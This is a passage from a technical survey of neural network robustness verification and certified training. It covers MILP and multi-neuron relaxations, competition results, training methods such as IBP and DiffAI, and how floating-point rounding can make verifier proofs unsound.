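A linear program can also quickly confirm that a counterexample exists, given the right sign for every ReLU. Together, these two facts make the search for a counterexample NP-complete. This result concerns the hardest networks of each size, so it doesn't predict how long a particular network will take to check. Four tools in the 2026 competition solved all 100 formulas in Manino's benchmark, which have up to 100 variables each.

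### Mixed-integer refinement in RefineZono and RefinePoly

An older way to handle the cases is to leave them to a general-purpose solver. Let x be the input of an unstable ReLU, with bounds l and u, and let y be its output. Introduce a new variable a that can only be 0 or 1, and require

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u·a and y ≤ x − l·(1 − a).

If a = 1, the second and fourth conditions force y = x. If a = 0, the first and third force y = 0. The conditions therefore describe the ReLU exactly. Together with the affine layers, they form a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers.

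If we let a take any value from 0 to 1, the problem becomes an ordinary linear program, which is much easier to solve. Eliminating a from the last two conditions then gives

y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l),

which is DeepPoly's upper line. With y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x, this is the triangle that DeepPoly's designers rejected for back-substitution because it has two lower bounds. A solver can handle both.

A MILP solver also uses branch and bound internally, and it slows down quickly as the number of unstable neurons grows. *Boosting Robustness Certification of Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) therefore uses MILP selectively. Its system, RefineZono, starts with a DeepZ analysis, then uses MILP to tighten neurons' intervals in the early layers. It switches to linear programs in later layers and can rely on zonotopes alone in the last ones. Each refined interval improves the parallelogram for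 that neuron's ReLU, or shows that the neuron is stable and needs no approximation.

In a toy network with two inputs in [0, 1], for example, DeepZ bounds the inputs of the second layer's ReLUs to [0.5, 3] and [−1.5, 1], and the MILP solver raises the lower bounds to 1 and −1. With these tighter bounds, a linear program shows that the correct output is at least 3.25 and the other at most 3, which proves robustness. DeepZ alone gives a lower bound of 1.65 for the correct output and an upper bound of 3.6 for the other. Even subtracting its formulas for the two outputs symbol by symbol gives a lower bound of only −0.45 on the margin.

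RefineZono can stop a MILP solver early because the solver still returns a valid bound on the optimum. Apart from rounding errors in the solver, stopping early reduces precision but not soundness. To allocate solver time, RefineZono first discards neurons whose ReLU output is certainly 0. It ranks the rest by interval width and by the total size of their outgoing weights, then adds the two ranks. The best-ranked neurons get the full time limit, and the next group gets a limit based on how long the first group took.

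RefineZono was faster than an earlier MILP-based verifier at complete verification of a network with three layers of 50 neurons. On a network with nine layers of 200 neurons, it took 14 minutes to verify images that the earlier method hadn't finished after several days.

Singh and colleagues suggested combining the same refinement with DeepPoly, and ERAN's RefinePoly does this. In our example, DeepPoly's upper bound on x7 is 3, and a MILP solver would reduce it to the true value of 2. Back-substitution can't use this number, because it replaces x7 with x5 + x6 and moves on. A linear program can. From x5 + x6 ≤ 2 and x5 ≤ 2 it follows that

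x11 ≤ 1.5·x5 + 0.5·x6 + 2 = x5 + 0.5(x5 + x6) + 2 ≤ 5,

which proves property B again.

### Relaxing several neurons together

The inequality x5 + x6 ≤ 2 links the outputs of two ReLUs, so no method that encloses each ReLU separately can produce it. Singh, Ganvir and colleagues introduced kPoly in *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification* (2019) to find such inequalities without an exact solver.

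kPoly takes a group of k neurons in the same layer and first bounds sums and differences of their inputs, as well as the inputs themselves. In the example, x3 + x4 = 2·x1 and x3 − x4 = 2·x2, so both lie in [−2, 2]. The pair (x3, x4) is therefore confined to the diamond from the section on zonotopes. kPoly then cuts this region according to the signs of the inputs, which gives up to 2ᵏ pieces. The ReLUs are affine on each piece, so their outputs there can be computed exactly:

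- If x3 and x4 are both positive, x5 + x6 = x3 + x4 ≤ 2.
- If only one of them is positive, x5 + x6 equals that one, which is at most 2.
- If neither is positive, x5 + x6 = 0.

Finally, kPoly computes the convex hull of the pieces, which is the smallest convex region that contains them all. Since x5 + x6 ≤ 2 holds on every piece, it also holds on the hull. Adding this inequality to the linear program proves B as before, but without any whole-number variables. The verifier still splits cases, but only for a few neurons, and then merges the cases into a single convex shape so that it continues with one problem instead of several.

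The number of pieces doubles with each added neuron, and exact convex hulls take a lot of computation even in a few dimensions, so the groups have to be small. PRIMA instead computes approximate hulls, which are slightly larger but much faster to find, so it can use many overlapping groups. It also works for sigmoid and tanh activations.

On the 6x100 MNIST network from ERAN's table of undecided images, kPoly proved 441 images robust, compared with roughly 160 for DeepPoly and 510 for PRIMA. Müller and colleagues report that, across all their experiments, PRIMA verified up to 20 percent more images than earlier methods on ReLU networks, up to 30 percent more on sigmoid networks, and up to 34 percent more on tanh networks. The gains are small where single-neuron bounds are already tight, as on networks trained for certification.

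Current tools can include joint inequalities without a linear programming solver. The trick is the same as for sign constraints. Since 2 − x5 − x6 is never negative, we may add any positive multiple of it to an upper bound. Half of it gives

x11 ≤ 1.5·x5 + 0.5·x6 + 2 + 0.5(2 − x5 − x6) = x5 + 3 ≤ 0.5·x3 + 4 ≤ 5.

Optimisation researchers call an extra inequality of this kind a cutting plane. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, combines cutting planes with branch and bound, according to Ladner and colleagues.

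### The convex relaxation barrier

In 2019, Salman, Yang and colleagues studied how much more precise single-neuron methods could become. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* shows that many verifiers of the time, including Fast-Lin, DeepZ, DeepPoly and CROWN, approximate the same optimisation problem, which encloses each ReLU in its own triangle and uses the tightest neuron intervals the triangles allow. Its solution is the best bound any method in this family can reach, like the 5.5 for x11 in our example.

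To find the limit on real networks, they solved the full problem, with separate linear programs for the bounds of individual neurons. The experiments took more than 22 years of processor time. They compared the results with those of fast verifiers, which give lower bounds on the safe radius, and with PGD attacks, which give upper bounds. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, with both ordinary and robust training, the exact solution closed little of the gap between these bounds. So the remaining gap came mostly from relaxing each neuron by itself, or from attacks that had missed counterexamples, rather than from shortcuts in the fast verifiers.

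The barrier applies only to methods that treat neurons separately and don't split cases, so it doesn't limit branch and bound, MILP solvers or joint relaxations. It was also found experimentally on particular networks, so other networks might be able to compute the same functions in a form that is easier to analyse.

### Which functions convex relaxations can analyse exactly

Baader, Müller and colleagues studied that possibility in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, published in 2024. For a given function, they ask whether any ReLU network computes it in a way that lets the analysis return its exact range on every input box. For functions of one variable, interval arithmetic fails even for some simple convex functions made of straight pieces, while more precise relaxations can handle a larger class.

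With two or more variables, even the triangle relaxation fails for some very simple functions. The maximum of two numbers shows the difficulty. One way to compute it is

max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y).

If x and y lie in [0, 1], then x − y lies in [−1, 1], and the triangle's upper line gives

max(x, y) ≤ y + 0.5(x − y) + 0.5 = 0.5·x + 0.5·y + 0.5 ≤ 1.5,

although the true maximum is 1. The theorem says that rewriting the network can't fix this for all boxes, however many neurons or layers we add. A single split on the sign of x − y does fix it, since the output is then just x or just y.

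Joint relaxations can do more, but Mao, Zhang and Vechev prove in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that they are also incomplete, even if they treat any fixed number of neurons and layers as precisely as a convex shape allows.

For example, let x range over [−1, 1], and let the first layer compute p = ReLU(x) and q = ReLU(−x). At least one of p and q is always 0, so their minimum is always 0. But (p, q) can be either (1, 0) or (0, 1), and any convex region containing both points also contains their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5). If a later layer computes the minimum of p and q, an analysis that passes a convex region between the layers must allow an output of 0.5. Relaxing both layers together would solve this case, but by the theorem, any fixed limit on the number of layers relaxed together is too small for some other network.

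Mao, Zhang and Vechev also give two ways around their result. One is to divide the input region into suitable convex pieces, which is the aim of branch and bound. The other is to add a moderate number of extra ReLUs to the network, which leave its function unchanged but make the joint relaxation exact. The second method doesn't work for single-neuron relaxations.

These theorems are about exact ranges, which certification rarely needs, since an imprecise bound is good enough if the true margin is large. The earlier *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2020) proves that for every continuous function on a bounded region and every error tolerance, some ReLU network approximates the function and has interval bounds that are correct to within that tolerance. So a network can be both accurate and certifiable even with plain interval bounds. The theorem doesn't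 guarantee that such a network has a practical size or that training would find it.

### Where verification stands

The international verification competition gives the best picture of which methods work in practice. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the best tools seemed to be converging on GPU-based linear bound propagation combined with branch and bound. In the main track, α,β-CROWN came first with 1,566.9 points out of 1,600, followed by NeuralSAT with 1,430.2 and the zonotope-based PyRAT with 1,228.4.

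The organisers presented the 2026 results in Lisbon in July and drew the same conclusion. α,β-CROWN won again, with 2,344.0 out of 2,400 points, and solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track. A new tool, Vibecheck, came second with 2,278.6. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. Vibecheck combines most of the techniques described so far, including zonotopes, tuned slopes, MILP solving and branch and bound on a graphics processor.

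The same competition offers a rough measure of how much splitting helps. A deliberately basic entrant, SuperSimple, searches for counterexamples with PGD, tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and gives up if neither proves the property. These are the numbers of properties that it and α,β-CROWN proved on five benchmarks, not counting counterexamples:

| Benchmark | SuperSimple | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 54 | 139 |
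| Sentence classification | 161 | 418 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 0 | 127 |
| Small image classifiers (CORA) | 21 | 25 |
| Malware classification | 120 | 121 |

On the last two benchmarks, splitting and the winner's other refinements made almost no difference. The designers of the CIFAR-100 benchmark had removed every image that plain CROWN could verify, so the 0 there is less significant than it looks. SuperSimple also ran without a graphics processor, so some of the differences may come from the hardware.

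The largest network in the competition is VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of the network's properties in 2026, but this doesn't mean it can certify ordinary robustness for networks of that size in general. The properties range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values, and if only a few pixels can change, most neurons stay stable. Some other large networks in the competition have very few inputs. One family with up to 67 million parameters has only two inputs, so a verifier can divide the input square into small pieces.

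Vision transformers are much harder to verify for their size. The two in the competition have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, and the benchmark's designers kept them shallow and narrow and replaced one type of layer to make verification feasible. They classify about 60 percent of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. The properties allow every pixel to change by up to 1/255. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 properties and left 77 undecided. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but the designers had removed images with known counterexamples, so the benchmark can't reliably expose a wrong "verified" answer. They had also removed images that were easy to verify, so 123 out of 200 understates how often α,β-CROWN would succeed on randomly chosen images.

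The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to difficulty. The number of unstable neurons matters more, and it can vary even between networks that compute the same function. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen's Relusplitter, also used in the competition, rewrites a network to make some stable neurons unstable without changing its outputs. On a benchmark that mixes original and rewritten networks, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 instances, PyRAT solved 94, and SuperSimple solved 52.

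Konstantin Kaulen measured how often branch and bound fails on a more typical task. He ran α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 test images for each of six convolutional networks trained to be certifiable, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The verifier reached the time limit on 2,994 of the 60,000 images, or 5 percent. It timed out on 14 percent of images for a wide CIFAR-10 network at ε = 2/255 and on 7 percent for a narrower network on the same task.

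## Training networks so that their bounds are tight

How often a verifier succeeds depends heavily on how the network was trained. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) compares two CIFAR-10 networks with the same seven-layer convolutional design, one trained against attacks and the other for certification. At ε = 2/255, a complete verifier with up to 600 seconds per image certified 1.2 percent of the first 500 test images on the attack-trained network and 64.4 percent on the certification-trained one. Yet the attack-trained network doesn't appear to be less robust, since it withstood AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, on 73.3 percent of test images, compared with 70.7 percent for the other.

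### Same size, same function, different bounds

Two networks that compute the same function can get very different bounds. Let x range over [−1, 1], and let two hidden neurons h₁ and h₂ both compute ReLU(x). One network outputs 3h₁ − 2.5h₂ and the other outputs 0.5h₁ + 0·h₂. Both compute 0.5·ReLU(x), so their outputs range over [0, 0.5]. Interval arithmetic and DeepPoly both find this exact range for the second network. For the first, both return [−2.5, 3], because they allow h₁ to be 1 while h₂ is 0, and h₁ to be 0 while h₂ is 1.

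The bounds are loose partly because the ReLUs are unstable. If the hidden neurons computed ReLU(x + 2), both would be stable and DeepPoly would be exact on either network. The weights also contribute, because large weights of opposite sign can cancel in the real network while the errors they multiply add up in the analysis. This happens with interval arithmetic even when every neuron is stable. With ReLU(x + 2), it bounds the first network's output by [−4.5, 6.5], although the true range is [0.5, 1.5].

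Ordinary training has little reason to prefer the second network. Its loss depends on the outputs for individual inputs, and those are identical.

### Putting the bounds into the loss

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly it does on the training examples. For classifiers the usual choice is cross-entropy, which we can write in terms of the margins mⱼ of the correct class over each other class j:

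loss(x) = log(1 + Σⱼ exp(−mⱼ(x))).

The loss is close to 0 when every margin is large and grows when any margin becomes negative. To train for robustness, one would like to minimise the largest loss anywhere in the perturbation set, but computing that exactly is as hard as complete verification. Adversarial training uses the loss at an input found by an attack such as PGD, which may be lower than the true worst case. Certified training replaces each margin with a verifier's lower bound Lⱼ:

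certified loss = log(1 + Σⱼ exp(−Lⱼ)).

A smaller margin always gives a larger loss, so

adversarial loss ≤ worst-case loss ≤ certified loss.

When the bounds come from interval arithmetic, the method is called interval bound propagation (IBP). Gradient descent can be used with these bounds because gradients can be backpropagated through the interval calculations as they are through an ordinary network.

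If we add 1 to the output of each of the two small networks above and treat the result as the margin in a two-class problem, the true margin is never below 1. The worst-case loss is therefore log(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.31. The second network's IBP loss is also 0.31. For the first, IBP's lower bound on the margin is 1 − 2.5 = −1.5, so its IBP loss is 1.70. Gradient descent on the IBP loss therefore reduces the weight of 2.5, and once that weight falls below 1, interval arithmetic can certify the network.

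Certified training also changes real networks in ways that make verification easier. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) retrained networks with all the main methods under the same conditions and found that certified training makes activations sparser, meaning that more neurons output 0.

### DiffAI

Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2018) introduced DiffAI, ETH Zurich's system for certified training, in *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks*. DiffAI pushes a shape through the network during training and computes the loss from the output shape. When the shape is a box, this is the same analysis that Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) used in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*.

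DiffAI can also use hybrid zonotopes, which write each variable as

x = c + b·β + g₁e₁ + … + gₘeₘ.

The noise symbols e₁ to eₘ are shared between variables, as in an ordinary zonotope, but β belongs to x alone. Without shared symbols, the shape is a box. Adding shared symbols makes the shape tighter but slower to compute. *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks* (Mirman, Singh and Vechev, 2019) added "abstract layers" that convert private noise, such as β, into shared noise, or back, at chosen points in the network. These layers affect only the analysis, so the network's outputs stay the same. With them, DiffAI could train ResNet-34, a 34-layer image classifier.

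Bounds on deep networks can be useless early in training. On networks such as ResNet-18, the error can grow from layer to layer until the numbers overflow before the program has computed a loss. Training therefore usually starts with ε near 0 and increases it gradually. According to *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026), the original IBP method did this over hundreds of passes through the data, while shifting emphasis from the ordinary loss to the certified one. Shi and colleagues shortened the process in 2021 by choosing initial weights that keep the boxes from growing too fast.

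### Why looser bounds often train better

DiffAI lets the user choose the domain, and boxes usually train the best network, even when a tighter domain is computationally feasible. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, trained the same convolutional MNIST network with five relaxations and certified each trained network with the relaxation used to train it, at ε = 0.3. They measured tightness on a separate, ordinarily trained network by plotting the share of images certified against ε and taking the area under the curve.

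| Relaxation | Tightness | Continuous? | Low sensitivity? | Certified after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | yes | yes | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | no | yes | 83.7% |
| CROWN with interval bounds for hidden layers | 2.15 | no | no | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | yes | no | 69.8% |
| CROWN / DeepPoly | 3.36 | no | no | 70.2% |

hBox keeps exact formulas for stable neurons and encloses unstable ones in boxes. It is never looser than IBP, so for any fixed network it certifies every image that IBP does. It follows that the best possible weights for hBox certify at least as many images as the best possible weights for IBP. Since hBox still ends up 3 points behind, gradient descent must be failing to find those weights. Jovanović and colleagues trace this to the two other properties in the table.

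Continuity means that a small change in the weights never makes a bound jump. CROWN's lower bound does jump for the function ReLU(x + w) + 1, where x lies in [−1, 1] and w is the parameter to train. The function's true minimum is 1 for every w between −1 and 1. CROWN finds this minimum when w ≤ 0, because it bounds the ReLU from below by 0. When w > 0, it uses the line x + w instead, and the bound becomes w. At w = 0.1, for example, the bound is 0.1. Reducing w to 0 would bring the bound back to 1, but the gradient points towards larger w. IBP's bound is 1 for every w between −1 and 1.

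Sensitivity describes how complicated the bounds are as functions of the weights. If we shift the first layer's weights by δ, IBP's bounds are piecewise linear in δ. DeepZ and CROWN use the slope u/(u − l), which depends on the weights. Later layers multiply and add these fractions, so the bounds become ratios of polynomials in δ. For a network with three affine layers of 100 neurons, their degree can reach 60,000. Such functions can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

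This explanation fits the table, but tightness, continuity and sensitivity all vary together there. A second experiment separates tightness from continuity. Jovanović and colleagues loosened IBP by widening each ReLU's input interval by up to a fixed amount. One version always added the full amount, which keeps the bounds continuous. Other versions added a varying part of it, which makes the bounds tighter but introduces jumps. When the fixed amount was 2, the continuous version certified 73.4 percent of images. A version with few jumps certified 78.3 percent, so the extra tightness helped more than the jumps hurt. A version with many jumps certified 24.9 percent.

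The paradox has exceptions. On one fully connected network for images of clothing, CROWN with interval bounds for the hidden layers beat IBP, 41.1 percent to 40.4 percent. But no tighter relaxation beat IBP consistently, and neither did any of the modified relaxations designed to repair continuity or sensitivity.

### Combining attacks with bounds

IBP training makes networks easy to certify, but they misclassify many unaltered images. The certified loss counts outputs that no input produces, so the network has to give up some of its flexibility to keep the boxes small. Newer methods aim for a loss between the adversarial and the certified one:

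- **SABR** uses PGD to find a damaging input in the perturbation set, then runs IBP on a small box around it instead of on the whole set.
- **TAPS** splits the network in two. It uses IBP for the first part and a PGD attack for the second, so that the overestimate from the first part and the underestimate from the second partly cancel.
- **MTL-IBP** takes a weighted average, (1 − α)·(PGD loss) + α·(IBP loss).

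These losses may be lower than the true worst case, so they can't be used to certify the network. A separate verifier does that after training, so the final certificate isn't affected. The verifier can also be much tighter than IBP. De Palma, Mao and colleagues, and Kaulen and colleagues all verify with branch and bound.

In practice α is small. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, lowered α from 0.05 to 0.0005 in a similar loss of their own. Ordinary accuracy rose as α fell. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then dropped sharply once α was too small to keep the bounds tight.

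Two methods from 2026 add a teacher, a network trained against attacks that is accurate but nearly impossible to certify. CC-Dist, De Palma's method, trains the new network to produce values similar to the teacher's just before the last layer. AD-CERT, from Melis and colleagues, instead trains the new network to give the same class probabilities on an attacked image as the teacher gives on the original, and adds the IBP loss.

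### How much accuracy certification costs

The table gives ordinary accuracy followed by certified accuracy, in percent. TinyImageNet is a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes. The first six rows come from Mao and colleagues, the seventh from Kaulen and colleagues, and the last two from Melis and colleagues.

| Training | CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | TinyImageNet, ε = 1/255 |
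|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.3 / not tested | 91.3 / not tested | 48.0 / not tested |
| Against PGD attacks | 88.7 / about 0 | 78.7 / about 0 | 46.8 / about 0 |
| IBP | 67.5 / 56.0 | 48.5 / 35.3 | 26.8 / 19.8 |
| TAPS | 74.4 / 61.3 | 50.0 / 35.3 | 28.6 / 21.6 |
| SABR | 77.9 / 63.6 | 52.7 / 35.3 | 30.6 / 21.0 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8 / 64.4 | 54.3 / 35.4 | 36.0 / 27.7 |
| MTL-IBP, retuned | 79.9 / 64.5 | 54.2 / 35.3 | 39.8 / 30.7 |
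| CC-Dist | 81.6 / 64.6 | 55.1 / 35.5 | 43.8 / 27.9 |
| AD-CERT | 79.2 / 65.1 | 53.7 / 35.8 | 40.1 / 28.2 |

The "about 0" entries are rough because Mao and colleagues tried only ten images per network, with 1,000 seconds for each. De Palma certified 17.4 percent of 500 TinyImageNet images for a network trained against attacks, so the TinyImageNet entry is probably too low.

Training with AD-CERT lowers ordinary accuracy by 12 points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 38 points at 8/255 and 8 points on TinyImageNet, compared with ordinary training. Compared with training against PGD attacks, the drops are 9, 25 and 7 points. The loss in robustness is smaller. At 8/255, the PGD-trained network withstands attacks on 35.9 percent of images, almost the same as the share that can be certified for the AD-CERT network. A network trained with EDAC, a stronger form of adversarial training, withstands attacks on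 42.5 percent.

At 8/255, certified accuracy has barely improved since the first IBP networks. Kaulen and colleagues retuned plain IBP and reached 51.0 percent ordinary and 35.4 percent certified accuracy, half a point below AD-CERT's certified figure. Differences this small may be noise. When De Palma trained CC-Dist six times at this ε, the 95 percent confidence interval for its average certified accuracy was plus or minus half a point. The best certified accuracy at 8/255 in Melis and colleagues' comparison is 40.4 percent, achieved by SortNet, a non-ReLU network whose architecture guarantees that no output changes by more than the largest change to any input value.

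At the smaller radii the newer methods clearly do better, but the best choice depends on how much ordinary accuracy the user will give up. On TinyImageNet, for example, Kaulen and colleagues found settings for SABR that give 42.1 percent ordinary and 27.4 percent certified accuracy, and others that give 40.6 and 28.9 percent. They recommend comparing methods over the full range of these trade-offs.

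Published figures are also likely to be somewhat too high because researchers commonly choose training settings by their results on the test images. Kaulen and colleagues did this too, and when they chose settings on held-out training images instead, every method had worse trade-offs on CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

### What interval analysis can and cannot certify

Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved that every continuous function can be approximated by a ReLU network whose interval bounds are as accurate as we like. Zi Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues later extended the theorem to other common activation functions. In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) proved a seemingly opposite result, that for any network that classifies just three points, there is a valid specification over those points that interval analysis cannot prove.

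The theorems are compatible because the order of the choices differs. In the first, we choose the tolerance and then get a network that meets it. In the second, we start with a network, and the property it fails on can depend on that network.

Three points on a line show the difference. Place them at −2, 0 and 2, and give the middle one a different label from the outer two. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so a classifier can be robust around all three at any radius r below 1. The following network achieves this for every k ≥ 1, using positive outputs for the middle class:

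s(x) = 1 − ReLU(k(x − a)) − ReLU(k(−x − a)), with a = 1 − 1/k.

The output is positive when |x| < 1 and negative when |x| > 1. Interval analysis proves robustness around the outer points for every r below 1, since only one ReLU is active there. Around 0, when r > a, it allows both ReLUs to reach their maximum of k(r − a) at once, which no single x can cause. The proof then succeeds only if 2k(r − a) < 1, or

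r < 1 − 1/(2k).

With k = 1, interval analysis proves robustness around 0 up to radius 0.5. With k = 10 it gets to 0.95, and with k = 500 to 0.999. We can reach any radius below 1 by making k large enough, but every fixed k leaves some radii just below 1 at which the network is robust but the proof fails.

Mirman and colleagues also prove a stronger limit for networks with one hidden layer. For any radius below 1, there is a finite set of points, spaced 2 apart, on which interval analysis cannot prove any such network robust at that radius. The approximation theorem doesn't restrict depth, so there is still a deeper network that interval analysis can prove robust on those points.

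De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. If they do, the approximation theorem implies that the limitation comes from the size of the network or from what training can find. For example, if the EDAC network is robust on the 42.5 percent of images where attacks fail, then some ReLU network approximates it closely enough for plain interval arithmetic to certify all of those images.

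## Rounding error and the difference between the model and the deployed network

The calculations so far treated weights, bounds and outputs as exact real numbers. Computers usually use floating-point numbers, which have limited precision, so both the verifier and the network make small rounding errors. A "verified safe" verdict can be wrong because rounding in the verifier made a bound too tight, or because rounding in the network produced an output that exact arithmetic would not. A verifier that accounts for its own rounding errors may still not account for the network's.

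### Why the order of addition matters

A floating-point number has a sign, a fixed number of significant binary digits and an exponent that sets its scale. Single precision keeps 24 binary digits and double precision keeps 53. If the exact result of an operation needs more digits, the computer rounds it to a nearby number that fits.

Double precision can represent every whole number up to 2⁵³, but just above that only even numbers fit. The default rule rounds 2⁵³ + 1 back down to 2⁵³. Working from left to right, a computer therefore gets

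2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ = 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 = 1.

Floating-point addition is not associative, so regrouping the terms of a sum can change the result. The result also depends on the precision. Single precision cannot represent every whole number above 2²⁴, so 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 in single precision and 1 in double.

A neural network's computation consists largely of long sums. A neuron that takes a whole MNIST image as input adds 784 products, and different programs add them in different orders. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, compared five implementations of the same convolutional layer in the machine learning library PyTorch and found that their rounding errors usually differed. The order can also change between runs on one machine. *TAO* (2025) attributes this partly to how schedulers divide the work and to the merging of several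 operations into one.

### Rounding bounds outward

A verifier can keep its bounds valid despite its own rounding errors by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. With this outward rounding, interval arithmetic in double precision encloses 2⁵³ + 1 in [2⁵³, 2⁵³ + 2]. Subtracting 2⁵³ leaves [0, 2], which contains the exact answer, 1.

Linear bounds need more care because their coefficients multiply variables that can be positive or negative. For an unstable ReLU with l = −2 and u = 1, DeepPoly's upper line is y ≤ x/3 + 2/3. On a computer that keeps only three decimal digits, rounding 1/3 and 2/3 up gives 0.334x + 0.667, which equals −0.001 at x = −2. The ReLU's output there is 0, so the rounded line is no longer an upper bound.

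Singh and colleagues solve this in DeepPoly by storing each coefficient as an interval, here [0.333, 0.334] and [0.666, 0.667]. For an upper bound, DeepPoly uses the endpoints that give the largest result. The bound is then 0.001 at x = −2 and 1.001 at x = 1, just above the true outputs of 0 and 1.

Back-substitution depends on the sign of each coefficient, so when a coefficient's interval contains both positive and negative values, DeepPoly replaces the whole term with a numeric bound and substitutes it no further. For sigmoid and tanh, rounding can tilt the upper line until it cuts through the curve, which happens often when the perturbation is small. DeepPoly detects this and encloses the neuron in a box instead.

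DeepZ also uses intervals for the centres and coefficients of its zonotopes. Its formulas rely on regrouping terms, which isn't exact in floating point, so Singh and colleagues add small error terms to cover the difference.

ETH Zurich's SRI Lab describes ERAN as sound under floating-point arithmetic, except for the linear and mixed-integer solvers in RefineZono and RefinePoly. These solvers calculate in ordinary floating point. If one of them returns a smallest possible margin slightly above zero when the true value is slightly below, the result is a false proof. ERAN's complete mode also relies on a mixed-integer solver, so it presumably has the same weakness. Jia and Rinard mention solvers that return exact or safely rounded results, but these were slow, and nobody had yet used them to verify neural networks.

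Jia and Rinard found that rounding errors can, in practice, lead a complete verifier to certify images that have adversarial examples within the certified radius. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues showed in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021) that a network's designer can exploit a solver's numerical errors to obtain a false proof of robustness.

### Theoretical and practical soundness

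Outward rounding makes a verifier's results reliable for the network in exact arithmetic, but the deployed network runs in floating point. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds cover the network's outputs in exact arithmetic. It is practically sound if they cover every output the deployed program can produce, with that program's precision, rounding and order of operations. If the order varies between runs, a single input can have several outputs, and the bounds must include all of them.

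Szász and colleagues prove their results for a sum of constants. Neural networks contain these sums, so any problem that occurs in such a sum can also occur in a network.

They first show that interval arithmetic with outward rounding always gives an interval that contains the exact sum. The interval also contains the deployed program's result if the interval computation uses the program's order of operations and precision. For example, a program that computes 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ in double precision returns 0, and interval arithmetic in the same order gives [0, 2], which contains 0.

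The second result is that the interval can miss the program's output if the order in which the program adds the terms is unknown or varies. Suppose the verifier evaluates 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 instead. Every step is exact, so it returns [1, 1], which is the tightest bound on the exact sum but doesn't contain the program's 0. The interval can also miss the output if the verifier and the program use different precisions. A double-precision analysis of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives [1, 1], but a single-precision program returns 0. A more precise verifier doesn't help, because its bounds only get closer to the exact value.

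Both results extend to ERAN's domains. On a sum of constants, DeepPoly's back-substitution reduces to ordinary interval arithmetic. DeepZ gives wider intervals, but Szász and colleagues prove that these can also fail to contain the program's output.

A verifier could evaluate the sum in the two orders that give the smallest and largest possible results, but no simple rule finds those orders. For instance, adding the numbers from largest to smallest, by value or by absolute value, doesn't always give the smallest result. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the orders is NP-hard, because a closely related problem is known to be.

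Müller and colleagues claim that GPUPoly covers every rounding mode and every order of operations. According to Murray's *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026), GPUPoly widens each product to the next representable number in each direction before adding it to a sum. For 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1, this gives an interval of roughly [−2, 4], which includes the 0 produced by the other order. But the widening allows for only about one rounding error per product, and errors in a long sum can add up to much more, so it seems doubtful that the claim holds for every sum. Szász and colleagues didn't test GPUPoly, and Murray assumes the claim about orders is true.

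### A test on specially built networks

Szász and colleagues made five networks from an MNIST classifier that work normally in one computing environment and misclassify almost everything in another. Two of them depend on the precision of the arithmetic and three on the order of additions.

The precision networks classify 98.11 percent of test images correctly at one precision and 0.11 percent at the other. Szász and colleagues tested the three order networks in eight environments, which combined two software libraries, processors with and without a GPU, and two batch sizes. The first network failed in five environments, the second in one, and the third in none. In PyTorch on a GPU, changing only the batch size from one to ten raised the first network's accuracy from 0.11 percent to 98.11 percent.

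Szász and colleagues then ran ten verifier configurations on the first 100 MNIST test images. They tested each configuration on one precision network and all three order networks, and they also tested most configurations on the older network by Zombori and colleagues, which targets errors in the verifier's solver. A configuration passed a test only if it certified none of the 100 images.

| Configuration | Precision | Order, easiest | Order, harder | Order, hardest | Older solver test |
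|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepZ | missed | passed | passed | missed | passed |
| DeepPoly | missed | passed | passed | missed | passed |
| RefineZono | missed | passed | passed | missed | solver error |
| RefinePoly | missed | passed | passed | missed | missed |
| MIPVerify | missed | passed | missed | missed | missed |
| MN-BaB | missed | passed | missed | missed | missed |
| β-CROWN, 32-bit | missed | passed | missed | missed | not tested |
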